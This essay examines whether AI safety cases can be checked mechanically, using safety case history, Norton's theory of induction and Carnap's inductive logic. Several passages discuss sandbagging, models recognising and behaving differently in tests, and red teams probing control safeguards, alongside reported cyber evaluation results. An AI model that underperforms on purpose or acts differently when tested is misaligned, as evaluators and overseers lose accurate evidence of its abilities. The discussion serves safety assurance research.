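# Can AI safety cases be checked by a fixed procedure, or must they rest on judgement guided by maxims?

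## Safety cases and two ways of checking them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write one before they build or run something dangerous, and a regulator reads it before giving permission. Since 2024, researchers and developers have been adapting the idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer that wants to release such a model would write a safety case for the release, and somebody would then have to check the reasoning.

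People disagree about how to check a safety case. Some think a good enough set of instructions could determine whether a case passes, no matter who applied them. Others think experienced people have to judge each case, with general advice that guides them but doesn't settle the verdict.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) defines three terms for its inspectors in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). A claim is a statement that someone can show to be true or false with appropriate confidence. One of ONR's examples is that reactor fuel keeps its fission products contained in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Evidence is the set of facts behind the claim, such as test results, safety calculations or operating records. The argument explains why those facts are enough to support the claim. In a real case the claims form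 a tree, in which a broad claim at the top rests on narrower ones, down to claims narrow enough for a test result to bear on them directly.

For AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds two components, an objective and a scope. The objective defines "safe enough", for instance as a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, namely which version of the model it covers, who has access to it, and for how long. Buhl and colleagues also insist that a safety case is about outcomes, so a developer that has run every recommended test must still explain why the results show that its model is safe enough.

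### From Windscale to frontier AI

Safety cases come from the British nuclear industry. *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, in Nuclear Engineering International, traces the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate to a 1957 fire in a plutonium production pile at Windscale. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, the year of a later Nuclear Installations Act. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sites licensed under the 1965 Act must still produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

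Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. *Regulatory reform*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, identifies the chemical accidents at Flixborough in England (1974) and Seveso in Italy (1976) as the turning point, after which European law on major accident hazards extended the approach beyond nuclear power. Fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, and by 1992 Britain had safety case regulations for offshore operators.

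Before safety cases, assurance in these industries meant following specific design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not push companies to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases put the burden of explanation on the company, but they are also harder to review. It is usually clear whether a company has followed a rule, whereas the reviewer of a safety case has to decide whether a one-off argument is good enough. Buhl and colleagues concede that inadequate cases might sometimes pass as a result. ONR lets the operator choose the format and offers its guide to support inspectors' "regulatory judgement". Inspectors also use ONR's nine numerical targets to aid that judgement.

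Detailed proposals for frontier AI safety cases appeared in 2024. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), sorted the available arguments into four kinds. An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. A control argument relies on safeguards, such as monitoring, that would stop a capable model. A trustworthiness argument relies on the model behaving as intended even where it could do harm, and a deference argument relies on the verdict of AI advisers that have themselves earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four in roughly that order as models improved. Feakins and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities both draw on this paper and that of Buhl and colleagues to define safety cases. They also note that the UK AI Security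 Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, made safety cases a research agenda in 2024.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, criticise the resulting AI safety cases. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case starts with the design and grows until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model on the ground that tests found nothing bad. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. If their description of the AI work is fair, a typical case depends mostly on one kind of inference, from test results to a claim about what the model can do in the world.

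### Deductive and inductive steps

A step in an argument is deductive if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. For example, every shop in the street closes on Sundays and the bakery is in the street, so the bakery closes on Sundays. A step is inductive if its premises support its conclusion but could be true even if the conclusion is false. For example, the bakery has closed every Sunday for a year, so it will be closed this Sunday. That is reasonable to believe, but it will be wrong if the baker opens specially before Christmas.

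The wording of an inductive step is a poor guide to its strength. "The last fifty customers paid by card, so the next one will" is worded much like the sentence about Sundays but is a good deal weaker, because shops keep regular hours and customers do not coordinate how they pay. That shops keep regular hours is a warranting fact, which is a fact about a particular domain that makes an inductive step in that domain a good one. The philosopher of science John Norton holds that good induction always rests on such facts and never on universal rules.

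### A small safety argument

The following argument is short enough to examine whole.

1. The model failed all 100 test tasks.
2. The tasks cover what the harm requires.
3. Elicitation was good enough to reveal the ability.
4. So the model cannot cause the harm.

Elicitation is the attempt, during testing, to get the best performance a model is capable of, through better prompts, tools such as a web browser, or extra training on examples of the task. The argument is an illustration that no developer has submitted, and the hundred tasks are imaginary. It simplifies a template from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it is not capable enough.

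Their template starts from that broad claim and divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which testers can list in advance, and novel ones, for which the developer has to rely on monitoring after release. Each conventional attack is turned into a risk model that specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can test that directly, so Goemans and colleagues use "capture the flag" challenges as proxy tasks, in which the contestant breaks into a target system to find a hidden string of characters. The developer then has to show that the AI model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. This standard compares grades of attacker and allows some successes, whereas the four-line version requires total failure because that is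 easier to reason about.

Line 2 summarises the template's claims about whether the proxy tasks are adequate, and line 3 summarises its claims about elicitation. Goemans and colleagues give defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in a safety case) for both lines. One defeater for line 2 is that a developer under commercial pressure has a motive to pick tasks on which its model does badly. One for line 3 is that a hostile state may have private data on software vulnerabilities and use it to train the model to a level that the testers never reached. The model might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging, though in 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it.

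Line 4 follows deductively from the other three if lines 2 and 3 are read strictly. Suppose the model can cause the harm (H). By line 2, it can then do at least one of the 100 tasks (A), and by line 3, it then succeeded at least once in testing (S). But line 1 records no successes, so the model cannot cause the harm. In symbols, H → A, A → S and not-S together yield not-H. All the uncertainty is about whether H → A and A → S are true, and any support for those two premises is inductive.

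A looser reading is just as natural. Goemans and colleagues say in one place that proxy tasks are adequate if failure on them *implies* that the risk is of no concern, and in another that they are adequate if they are *strong indicators* of real ability. On the second wording, line 4 no longer follows with certainty, and the final step is itself inductive. The choice of reading changes where a checker has to look for the weakness, but not how safe the model is.

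### Fixed procedures, maxims and judgement

Driving has everyday examples of both. A speed camera applies a fixed procedure, a set of instructions settled in advance that gives the same verdict on the same input, whoever or whatever carries it out. "Drive to the conditions" is a maxim, a general piece of guidance that takes skill to apply correctly. A learner can recite it and still go too fast on black ice. When a lorry driver with thirty years' experience decides that forty is too fast for a particular bend that night, that is judgement, a reasoned verdict that the stated rules and evidence do not fully determine. Another good driver might settle on a different speed without either being at fault.

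"Look for what would defeat the claim" is a maxim for people who review safety cases. Michael Polanyi and Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists also depend on guidance of this kind. Some maxims resemble procedures but still require judgement. Goemans and colleagues, for example, advise testers to keep refining prompts and tools until they see no spurious failures and further effort brings diminishing returns. Testers must still recognise a spurious failure and decide how far returns have to diminish. A developer could turn the advice into a fixed procedure, say by stopping once three rounds in a row have each raised the score by less than one percentage point. Every tester would then stop at the same point, even if they were about to try a method that would have worked.

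People who write about AI safety cases already disagree about how far to turn guidelines into fixed rules. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to make guidelines into hard standards wherever appropriate, because holistic assessment may lack objectivity. Their model is aviation, where a navigation system must determine the aircraft's position to within a stated distance at a stated reliability. Feakins and colleagues reply that flexibility was the whole justification for safety cases, and that reducing them to rules removes it. Buhl and colleagues suggest using safety cases at the frontier, learning from them which practices work, and then writing precise rules for later systems whose capability level is by then familiar. That seems the most workable of the three proposals, though it leaves the newest models, where a mistake could do the most harm, to judgement.

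### Three things a check can test

People who disagree about whether a fixed procedure can check a safety case are sometimes talking about different checks. One tests whether the argument is well formed, another whether the evidence supports the claims, and another whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A fixed procedure may work for only some of these.

An argument is well formed if every claim is given some support, no reasoning is circular and the deductive steps are valid. A program can confirm that not-H follows from the three premises above. A simple structural rule would also have caught a fault that Feakins and colleagues found in the cyber template, where a claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence with no argument to connect them. But if the 100 hacking tasks were replaced with 100 hard crosswords, the four lines would keep the same form and the program would pass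 them again, although line 2 would be absurd.

A fixed procedure can check some of the evidence. The contestant in a capture-the-flag task either finds the flag or does not, so a script can score all hundred tasks, and an outside reviewer can rerun a sample, as Buhl and colleagues recommend for selected evaluations. That is enough to check line 1. For line 2, Goemans and colleagues propose expert opinion and experiments that measure how people of different skill levels do on the same tasks, but they warn that volunteers may lack the motives and constraints of real attackers. They also ask how anyone would know that the list of risk models is complete. Rerunning the tests cannot answer that question, and Goemans and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for the whole enterprise.

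Even if the reviewers accept the evidence, line 2 or line 3 may still be false, and somebody has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. A machine could do this by comparing a trustworthy estimate of the risk with an agreed limit. Goemans and colleagues doubt that anyone has such an estimate for frontier AI, so they state their objective in words. They treat the acceptable level of risk as a normative question that also depends on the system's benefits and must be settled outside the safety case. Developers' own policies mostly use capability thresholds instead of a risk estimate. These are levels of measured ability at which a developer or regulator requires stated safeguards, and someone has to justify where they are set.

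British nuclear law requires operators to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", rather than setting a single cut-off. Operators may reject a further safety measure only if it would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Even an inspector who has every relevant figure must still judge what counts as grossly disproportionate. A safety case may also be flawless in form and have excellent evidence, yet show a level of risk that no regulator would accept.

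### Where the example no longer applies

For the most capable models, line 1 is out of reach in cybersecurity. AISI has built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

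The figures soon went out of date. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also finished a second attack, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the first attack in 3 of 10. More recently, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI's newer model had an average success rate of 100% on a different set of network attack simulations, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

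These tests also show how easily line 3 can be wrong. To keep results comparable, AISI caps its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and it says the cap understates ability. GPT-5.5 fell short on one of the six longest tasks under the cap but solved it on every attempt without the cap. The network attack had a limit of 100 million tokens, and scores were still rising when the models reached it.

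None of this proves that the models can break into a well-defended organisation. In AISI's simulation the attacker already has access to the network, no defenders respond, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. A developer could therefore still try an inability argument limited to hardened systems, if it had tests with realistic defences to support line 2. The inability argument is easier to make for models some way behind the leaders, though perhaps not for long. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 got as far through "The Last Ones" as Claude Opus 4.5, a model less than seven months older.

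The simple cyber inability argument no longer works for leading models, but the control arguments that replace it, as Clymer and colleagues build them, have the same structure. The developer has to show that neither the model nor its users can get round the safeguards, and the evidence is that a red team, a group of testers playing the attacker, tried and failed. Someone still has to establish that the team tried hard enough and that its attempts covered the strategies open to a real attacker.

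## Whether induction has universal rules

Most of the doubt about a safety case lies in its inductive steps, such as the step from a hundred tests in which a model failed to show an ability to the claim that it lacks that ability. If all good inductive steps followed general rules, as valid deductions do, a checker could apply those rules to any safety case. John Norton, of the University of Pittsburgh, has argued since 2003 that there are no such rules. If he is right, logic doesn't supply a ready-made procedure for checking safety cases. It might still be possible to build one from facts about AI systems, and Norton's theory leaves more room for that than his slogan, "all induction is local", suggests.

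### Bismuth and wax

*A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003) starts by comparing two inferences. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Chemists routinely make inferences like the first, and textbooks give an element's melting point based on a few measurements. Nobody should rely on the second. Yet both have the form "some As are B, so all As are B", which philosophers call enumerative induction. John Stuart Mill, whose account of inductive method was the leading one in the late nineteenth century, thought that anyone who could explain such differences would have solved the problem of induction.

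Deductive rules don't have this problem. "A or B; not B; therefore A" is valid whatever sentences replace A and B. *There Are No Universal Rules for Induction* (Norton 2010) gives an example about quantum particles in a "singlet state", and a reader who doesn't know what a singlet state is can still see that the argument is valid. Norton calls a theory of induction formal if it is meant to provide a similar template, one that yields good inferences on any subject. He counts Bayesian reasoning, which updates probabilities by a formula, among the formal theories. Enumerative induction is the simplest such template, and it fails because a bad inference about wax fits it as well as a good one about bismuth.

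Restricting the template to uniform As would handle these cases correctly, since bismuth is uniform and wax is not, but "uniform" still needs a definition. Samples of bismuth differ in shape, size and location, so they are alike only in some respects. If "uniform" means "alike in whatever respects make the inference work", the rule is circular, because it tells people to generalise where generalising works. If it means that samples of a chemical element share their physical properties, the rule is informative, but it depends on a fact about chemistry and doesn't help with voters or language models.

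That fact also explains the difference without the template. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, though some elements, such as sulphur, have several solid forms with different melting points. "Wax" is a common name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which need not melt at the same temperature.

A puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman raises the same problem with a single kind of stone. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a future date, say the start of 2050, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The template therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although the second implies that emeralds first dug up after that date will be blue. Examining more green emeralds before then cannot decide between the two claims,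 because each one fits both.

W. V. O. Quine answered that "green" picks out a natural kind, a division found in nature, while "grue" does not. Norton objects that nobody has a universal account of natural kinds, and that scientists identify them from the main terms of their current theories. Restricting induction to natural kinds would also still allow bad inferences. Norton (2021) points out in *The Material Theory of Induction Stated and Illustrated* that a perfect cube is as natural a shape as any, but no chemist who found one perfectly cubic crystal of table salt would conclude that all salt crystals are perfect cubes. The chemist could infer that they all share its crystal system, which crystallographers define by the lengths and angles of a crystal's axes.

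That chapter's main example is Marie Curie's work on radium. She processed tons of ore residue and carried out several thousand crystallisations to get a few tenths of a gram. From that sample she reported that radium chloride forms crystals exactly like those of barium chloride, and Ernest Rutherford soon repeated this as a general truth. Neither of them needed hundreds of samples, because a century of crystallography had taught chemists that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. The exceptions, known as polymorphism, include carbon, which forms both graphite and diamond. Curie's claim that the two chlorides match could survive some exceptions, because radium and barium are so alike chemically that if one chloride had a second crystal form, the other probably would too.

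### Why the rules should be local

In *What Powers Inductive Inference?*, a later chapter of the same book, Norton (2021) brings together three arguments for his theory. One is that every universal template so far has failed. Some are too vague to apply, some permit bad inferences, and others need so many added conditions that they fit only one field. Another is that his theory accounts for the inferences scientists accept, because in each case he can find a background fact that makes the inference good. He admits that these two arguments would show that the theory is right but not why, and he offers the third to explain why.

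Norton's argument starts from the premise that an inductive conclusion goes beyond its evidence. Suppose someone concludes that a town's next winter will be snowy because every past one was. That inference is good in a stable climate but bad in a warming one. For any inductive rule, there are possible worlds in which people who followed it would go wrong, so anyone who uses the rule makes the factual assumption that they do not live in one of them. A critic might suspect that the inference still depends partly on a general rule. Norton answers that this rule would also go beyond the evidence, so it would also need a fact to back it. He thinks that once all the necessary facts are included, a rule adds nothing.

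Norton's other premise is that no single fact can back every induction. Mill had proposed the uniformity of nature, which is false if taken literally, because most things vary from place to place. The weaker claim that nature is uniform in *some* respects is true but does not specify which ones. Norton argues that joining all the local facts into one enormous fact would not help, because a person using it would have to find the part about their own subject and ignore the rest. They would then be relying on local facts, as he already recommends.

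The case for this second premise, that induction has no universal rules, is weaker than the case for the claim that inductions need facts. The snowy-winter argument shows that no inductive rule is reliable in every *possible* world, but it does not rule out a rule that is reliable in every field of study in the actual world. Norton also points to the long record of failed attempts to find a universal rule, and he expects the faults he finds in a sample of templates to turn up in the others. That expectation seems reasonable, but it is itself an induction from the templates he examined to all templates, which leaves the premise less certain.

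Local facts can make an induction very strong, as Norton illustrates with the series 1, 3, 5, 7. With no background, nothing favours one continuation over another. The next numbers might be 9 and 11 if the series is the odd numbers, 11 and 13 if it is 1 followed by the odd primes, or 2 and 7 if it is the decimal digits of 359/2,645. But in Galileo's work on falling bodies, the numbers are the relative distances that a body falls in successive equal intervals of time. He also held that the ratios are the same whatever the unit of time. If the unit doubles, the distances become 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 9 + 11, or 4, 12 and 20, which are again in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5.

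Very few series have that property. Norton reports a proof that the distance in the *t*-th interval must be proportional to *t*^*p* − (*t* − 1)^*p*, for some positive *p*. The second distance is three times the first, so 2^*p* − 1 = 3 and *p* is 2. The formula then reduces to 2*t* − 1, which gives the odd numbers. Galileo lacked the mathematics for the full proof, though he could have tried other simple series and seen them fail. Two measurements are therefore enough to settle an infinite series if the right fact is known. Even a hundred failed tests may settle much less if nobody knows a fact that connects them to the conclusion.

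### Simplicity and best explanation

Scientists also use general advice that sounds more sophisticated than enumerative induction, such as to prefer the simpler hypothesis or to infer the one that best explains the evidence. A safety reviewer might argue that the simplest explanation of a hundred failures is that the model can't do the tasks. Norton thinks that when such arguments are good, they are indirect appeals to facts about the subject.

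When a straight line and a curve fit a set of points about equally well, most scientists would choose the line because it is simpler. But a relationship that is a straight line in one choice of variables is a curve in another, so this preference makes sense only if the scientist has chosen the right variables. People who study growth prefer an exponential curve to a fifth-degree polynomial that fits as well, even though an exponential written as a polynomial has infinitely many terms. They know that growth tends to follow exponential laws, and they call a curve simple when it suits the process they think they are studying.

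Explanations depend on background knowledge in much the same way. In the 1920s Edwin Hubble found that the farther away a galaxy is, the more its light shifts towards red. Physicists at the time could explain this by the galaxies moving away, or by gravity slowing processes within them. Nobody proposed that a gas between the galaxies was reddening the light like a filter, because chemists knew of no substance that would shift all the lines of the spectrum evenly. Similarly, if a controlled study found that prayer heals the sick, a theist might take divine intervention as the best explanation, while an atheist would look for a flaw in the study. They would be applying the same rule to the same evidence, but would disagree because they started from different beliefs about the world.

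The philosopher Kevin Davey has proposed inference to the best explanation as a universal rule that could coexist with the rest of Norton's theory. Norton (2021), in *Author's responses*, replies that defenders of the rule have never made precise what an explanation is or why explaining adds support. He also doubts the step from "better than the other hypotheses we considered" to "good enough to believe", because it assumes that nobody has missed a better one. In the case of the hundred failures, the tests may be faulty, the testers may have used poor prompts, or the model may be holding back. A reviewer who had never heard of models holding back would not consider that possibility, and could then judge "it can't do the tasks" the best explanation without making any error in reasoning.

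Norton recommends finding the fact on which an inference depends and testing it, which even a believer in universal rules could do. This is practical because nobody knows how to measure the reliability of "infer the best explanation" in general, whereas chemists can investigate whether a particular salt has more than one crystal form. When such a fact is strong enough, adding it as a premise turns the induction into a deduction, though Norton thinks this is rare.

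### Critics of the theory

Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, accepts what Norton says about bismuth and wax. He likewise trusts the *Wall Street Journal* more than the *National Enquirer* because of what he knows about newspapers, though he notes that a more traditional philosopher would say such local habits rest on much more general principles. Kelly finds Norton's theory attractive in several respects, including its rejection of universal rules, but he doubts that it can explain how inductive knowledge began. Norton wrote in 2003 that to learn something by induction, people must already know the fact that makes the induction a good one. Kelly argues that before anyone had learned anything by induction, people knew only what they had observed, what followed from it deductively, and whatever can be known without experience. The fact that warranted the first induction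 must have been among these. Yet Norton's own examples of such facts, such as the uniformity of the elements, are generalisations that people learned by earlier inductions, so it seems that nobody could have made the first one.

This is a version of David Hume's problem of induction, the question of what entitles anyone to draw conclusions beyond what they have observed. Norton had claimed that the problem does not arise for his theory, and counted this as a merit. Kelly thinks it does arise, but adds that a theory of induction can be good without answering Hume. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* defends Norton against a related criticism by Richard Dawid, and agrees with Kelly that the natural place to challenge the theory is in cases where people seem to reason well without local background knowledge.

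Norton separates two questions that he says his earlier writing ran together: whether an inference is good, which depends on whether the warranting fact is true, and whether anyone can *know* that it is good, which depends on whether they know the fact. He says that in a mature science this knowledge rests on claims that support one another, like the beams of a building, with no bottom layer that has to come first. Scientists in a new field may have to guess at a warranting fact, and they then owe an "evidential debt" until later work confirms it. This describes chemistry fairly well, since later work has confirmed most such guesses, but it is less reassuring for frontier AI, where developers have to make release decisions while many of the facts they rely on are still guesses.

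John Worrall, another philosopher of science, defends universal rules. In *For universal rules, against induction* (2010), he argues that a convincing local induction must involve general principles, and that these need their own justification, so Norton still faces the problem of induction. Worrall's alternative is a sophisticated form of hypothetico-deduction, in which scientists derive predictions from a hypothesis and check them. Norton had already criticised the basic method in 2003, on which a hypothesis gains support whenever it entails something true. The combined claim "this triangle's angles add up to 180° and Freud was right" entails the part about the triangle, so measuring the triangle would support Freud. To block such cases, one has to say which parts of a hypothesis the evidence bears on, and Norton thinks only facts about the subject can settle that. A sophisticated version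 might do better, so the objection does not refute Worrall, but he still has to state a version that needs no local facts.

Worrall had defended fixed principles before, in an exchange with Larry Laudan that began in 1988. Laudan held that the methods of science change along with its theories. For example, he said, after researchers discovered the placebo effect, they stopped telling patients in medical trials who was getting the real drug, and later stopped telling the doctors too. Worrall replied that the principle of testing a hypothesis against its plausible rivals had stayed the same, and that the placebo effect was a new rival. He argued that without some fixed principle, nobody could say that a change of method was an improvement. Laudan thought that people could judge past changes by their best current standards, even if those standards change later.

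Worrall seems right that the principle "test the claim against its plausible rivals" stayed constant in the medical example. But it is very general, and nobody in 1900 could have learned from it to worry about placebos. It is equally good advice for a safety reviewer, who still needs to know what the rivals are. Such a principle is a maxim, and it could be valid everywhere without providing a fixed procedure for checking anything.

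Peter Achinstein, who took part with Norton, Kelly and Worrall in a 2008 symposium, defended the older inductive rules of Newton and Mill. Mill knew that a single instance is sometimes enough to support a generalisation and that thousands sometimes are not. But he then relied on the uniformity of nature, which leaves the person applying the rule to decide in which respects nature is uniform.

Julian Reiss, in a Durham University working paper, agrees with Norton that there is no universal formal theory of induction and that facts matter, but thinks Norton leaves out six other things on which inductions depend: theories, idealisations, the purpose of the inquiry, ethical values, norms of method and norms about concepts. Norton accepts theories if they are true, and idealisations if the false part makes no difference. For example, cosmologists can assume that matter is spread evenly through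 the universe when they work out its early temperature, but not when they explain how galaxies formed. A simulated company network with no defenders, like the one AISI uses, is an idealisation of this kind. It is good enough to establish whether a model can carry out a long chain of steps, but not whether the model would get past a working security team.

Norton firmly holds that ethical values have no bearing on how strongly evidence supports a claim. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was a question whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction that destroyed the planet. He holds that the severity of that outcome mattered only to the decision about what to do, not to the strength of the evidence. This separation is harder to maintain in a safety case, because someone has to decide how much support a claim needs before the case states it as established. It would be strange to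 require the same support when a mistake could kill thousands as when it would cause a short power cut.

McCaskey (2020), in *Reviving Material Theories of Induction*, agrees with Norton that formal theories of induction have caused endless trouble, but disputes his claim that philosophers have all sought formal rules for thousands of years. McCaskey points to a rich non-formal tradition that includes Aristotle, Cicero and the medieval logician John Buridan. On this view, people generalise well once they have formed the right concepts, and rules for inferring one sentence from another are irrelevant. Norton regards this as a separate tradition rather than an early form of his own theory, which is about how statements support one another. He agrees that concepts matter, and Curie's inference would have failed under almost any other description of her crystals. People who test AI models have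 a similar problem. "Good at hacking" may be a property that carries over from one situation to another, like a crystal system, or it may be one that does not, like the shape of a particular crystal.

### From failed tests to inability

Chemistry has a close parallel to the four-line safety argument. People failed for centuries to turn lead into gold, and chemists also failed for a long time to make organic matter from inorganic matter. Nobody could have told from the failures alone which was impossible and which only needed a better method. Norton observes that chemists could tell once they understood elements and compounds. Lead and gold are different elements, so no chemical process turns one into the other, but nothing in chemistry prevented making organic matter.

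A developer who infers inability from a hundred failed tests needs similar facts to support the inference. Line 2 holds only if causing the harm requires skills that the tasks test, so that a model capable of the harm would succeed at one or more of them. Line 3 holds only if the testers came close to the best performance anyone could get from the model, and the model tries as hard in a test as it would for an attacker. A problem with the test method can look like inability, as it did when GPT-5.5 failed the long task that it later solved, but only after AISI lifted its token cap.

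Line 3 also depends on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. The figure is a year old and comes from a single run, so it gives no rate for current models. But it shows that a model's awareness of tests can change a great deal during training, so a result from an early version may not hold for a later one. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily do badly on purpose, and might try harder. Still, a developer who assumes that behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use now has to support that assumption with evidence, just as a chemist would have to check for a second crystal form if the substance were known to have one.

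Curie's way of reducing that risk has an analogue in AI. A developer might claim only that a new model is no more capable of the harm than an older one that has been widely used without causing it. This comparison could be sound even if both models hide their abilities in tests, but only if they do so to the same degree. Curie could draw on extensive knowledge of chemistry to support the likeness between radium and barium, whereas two models from the same company may have been trained quite differently, and training can change how aware a model is of being tested.

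Another of Norton's critics, Alan Baker, suggests keeping the old templates as defaults, which people can rely on until they find a reason not to. Many reviews of safety cases work similarly, with a claim standing until someone finds a defeater. Norton replies that a default is sensible only if it is usually right, and that "all observed Fs have been G, so the next one will be" is nearly always wrong if F and G can be anything. He would require whoever makes the inference to show that it suits the case. In a safety case, the developer would then need positive evidence that its elicitation was good, and could not rely on the absence of objections to line 3. That seems better for a new kind of model, because reviewers are unlikely to know the objections yet.

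### What the argument about AI still needs

The lack of universal rules for induction does not rule out a fixed procedure for checking AI safety cases, because such a procedure has to work only on AI safety cases. Norton says that some domains may be large and have a well-defined logic of their own. His example is radioactive decay. The chance that an atom decays within a time *T* is 1 − exp(−*T*/τ), where τ is a constant for the element. Anyone who knows τ can work out how strongly to expect a decay with a pocket calculator. Norton also mentions DNA evidence and casino games, where known probabilities allow exact calculation.

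The argument therefore needs the further premise that people do not know facts about frontier models that are stable enough to support a local rule for the inferences in a safety case. Such a rule needs facts that are known, because people can only build what they know into a procedure, and stable, because the procedure stays the same while the models change. Philosophy cannot establish this premise, because it is a claim about a particular technology at a particular time. It may be true of one kind of model or inference and false of another.

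Even universal rules of induction would not be enough to give a fixed procedure. If "infer the best explanation" were valid everywhere, two experienced reviewers could still follow it and reach different verdicts because they disagreed about which explanation was best. Someone could therefore reject Norton's theory and still believe that safety cases need judgement.

A local rule may also exist but be of little use. Norton describes a small mass at rest on top of a frictionless dome with a particular shape. Newton's equations allow the mass to stay there forever or to start sliding at any moment, and they give no probability for either. Norton concludes that the right logic for the dome has only three values: necessary, possible and impossible. A machine could apply that logic perfectly, but its answer to whether the mass will move in the next minute would be "possible". If we know only that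 a new model might have a dangerous ability, a sound procedure would give the same unhelpful answer, because a more definite verdict would require information that nobody has.

So a good deal depends on whether AI systems are uniform, like bismuth, or variable, like wax, and the answer differs from one property to another. In one respect a model is more uniform than any element. Every copy of a given version has exactly the same weights (the numbers fixed by training that determine how it responds), whereas samples of an element can be impure. If testers run the same version many times on tasks drawn at random from a fixed set, with the same tools and limits, they can use ordinary statistics to estimate how often it succeeds under those conditions. This inference is good because the tasks are drawn at random, and a fixed procedure can already carry it out.

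The comparison with wax fits better once the conditions change. A model's name then covers many combinations of weights, prompts, tools and computing budget, which can perform very differently. New versions under the same name can also differ, as AISI found with Claude Mythos Preview within about a month. A rule based on the first results would have been out of date before most regulators could have approved it.

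This could change. Norton notes that before chemists knew which substances were elements, they found it quite hard to say which properties all samples of a substance would share. The study of AI models could make a similar advance, for instance if researchers learned which abilities reliably occur together, or could tell from a model's internal workings whether it was trying. Norton expects that complete methods of induction, if they ever arrive, will be specialised to narrow domains. In AI, they are most likely to arrive for older models that no longer change and for harms that testers have long experience with. For the newest models, someone still has to argue in each case that failure on the test tasks means the model could not cause the harm in question.

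## What no mechanical method of induction can do

Norton's case against universal rules of induction rests largely on examples, so an opponent can always hope that the next rule will do better. In the 1940s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to provide a universal rule, a logic for calculating how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. Hilary Putnam replied in 1963 with a proof that no computer program could do everything such a logic should do. The proof is hard to evade, but it applies to programs that must cope with every pattern a computer could generate, and safety reviewers aren't expected to do that.

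### Carnap's degree of confirmation

In deductive logic, evidence either entails a hypothesis or doesn't. Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), treated inductive support as partial entailment, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. To calculate it, he listed every way things could turn out. Suppose a model attempts three tasks, and the only fact to record about each is whether the model fails. There are eight possible records. Carnap gives each record a positive weight, *m*, so that the weights add up to 1. The degree to which evidence *e* confirms hypothesis *h* is then the weight of the records in which both are true, divided by the weight of those in which *e* is true:

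c(*h*, *e*) = *m*(*h* and *e*) / *m*(*e*)

The result depends on the weights. Suppose each record has an equal weight of 1/8 and the model has failed the first two tasks. Two records fit that evidence, one with a third failure and one without. They weigh the same, so the degree of confirmation for a third failure is 1/2. It would also be 1/2 if the model had passed both tasks. Carnap rejected equal weights, even though they look fair, because anyone who used them would never learn from experience.

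He preferred to give equal weight to each possible *number* of failures. Three, two, one and no failures get 1/4 each, and records with the same number of failures split that 1/4 equally. Three failures can happen in only one way, so that record gets the whole 1/4. Two failures can happen in three ways, so each of those records gets 1/12. After two failures, the degree of confirmation for a third is 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/12), which is 3/4.

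If we record only whether a model fails each task, Carnap's formula gives a probability of (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will fail the next one, where *f* is the number of failures in *n* tasks. After a hundred failures in a hundred tasks, this is 101/102, or about 99%. But the probability that the model would fail all of 10,000 such tasks, including the first hundred, is only 101/10,001, or about 1%, and for infinitely many tasks it is 0. Carnap thought this was harmless. He argued that an engineer who calls a law of mechanics reliable means that a particular bridge will stand up, not that the law holds everywhere in space and time. The conclusion that a model *cannot* cause a harm is more like the claim that the law holds everywhere, because it covers every attempt that anyone might make.

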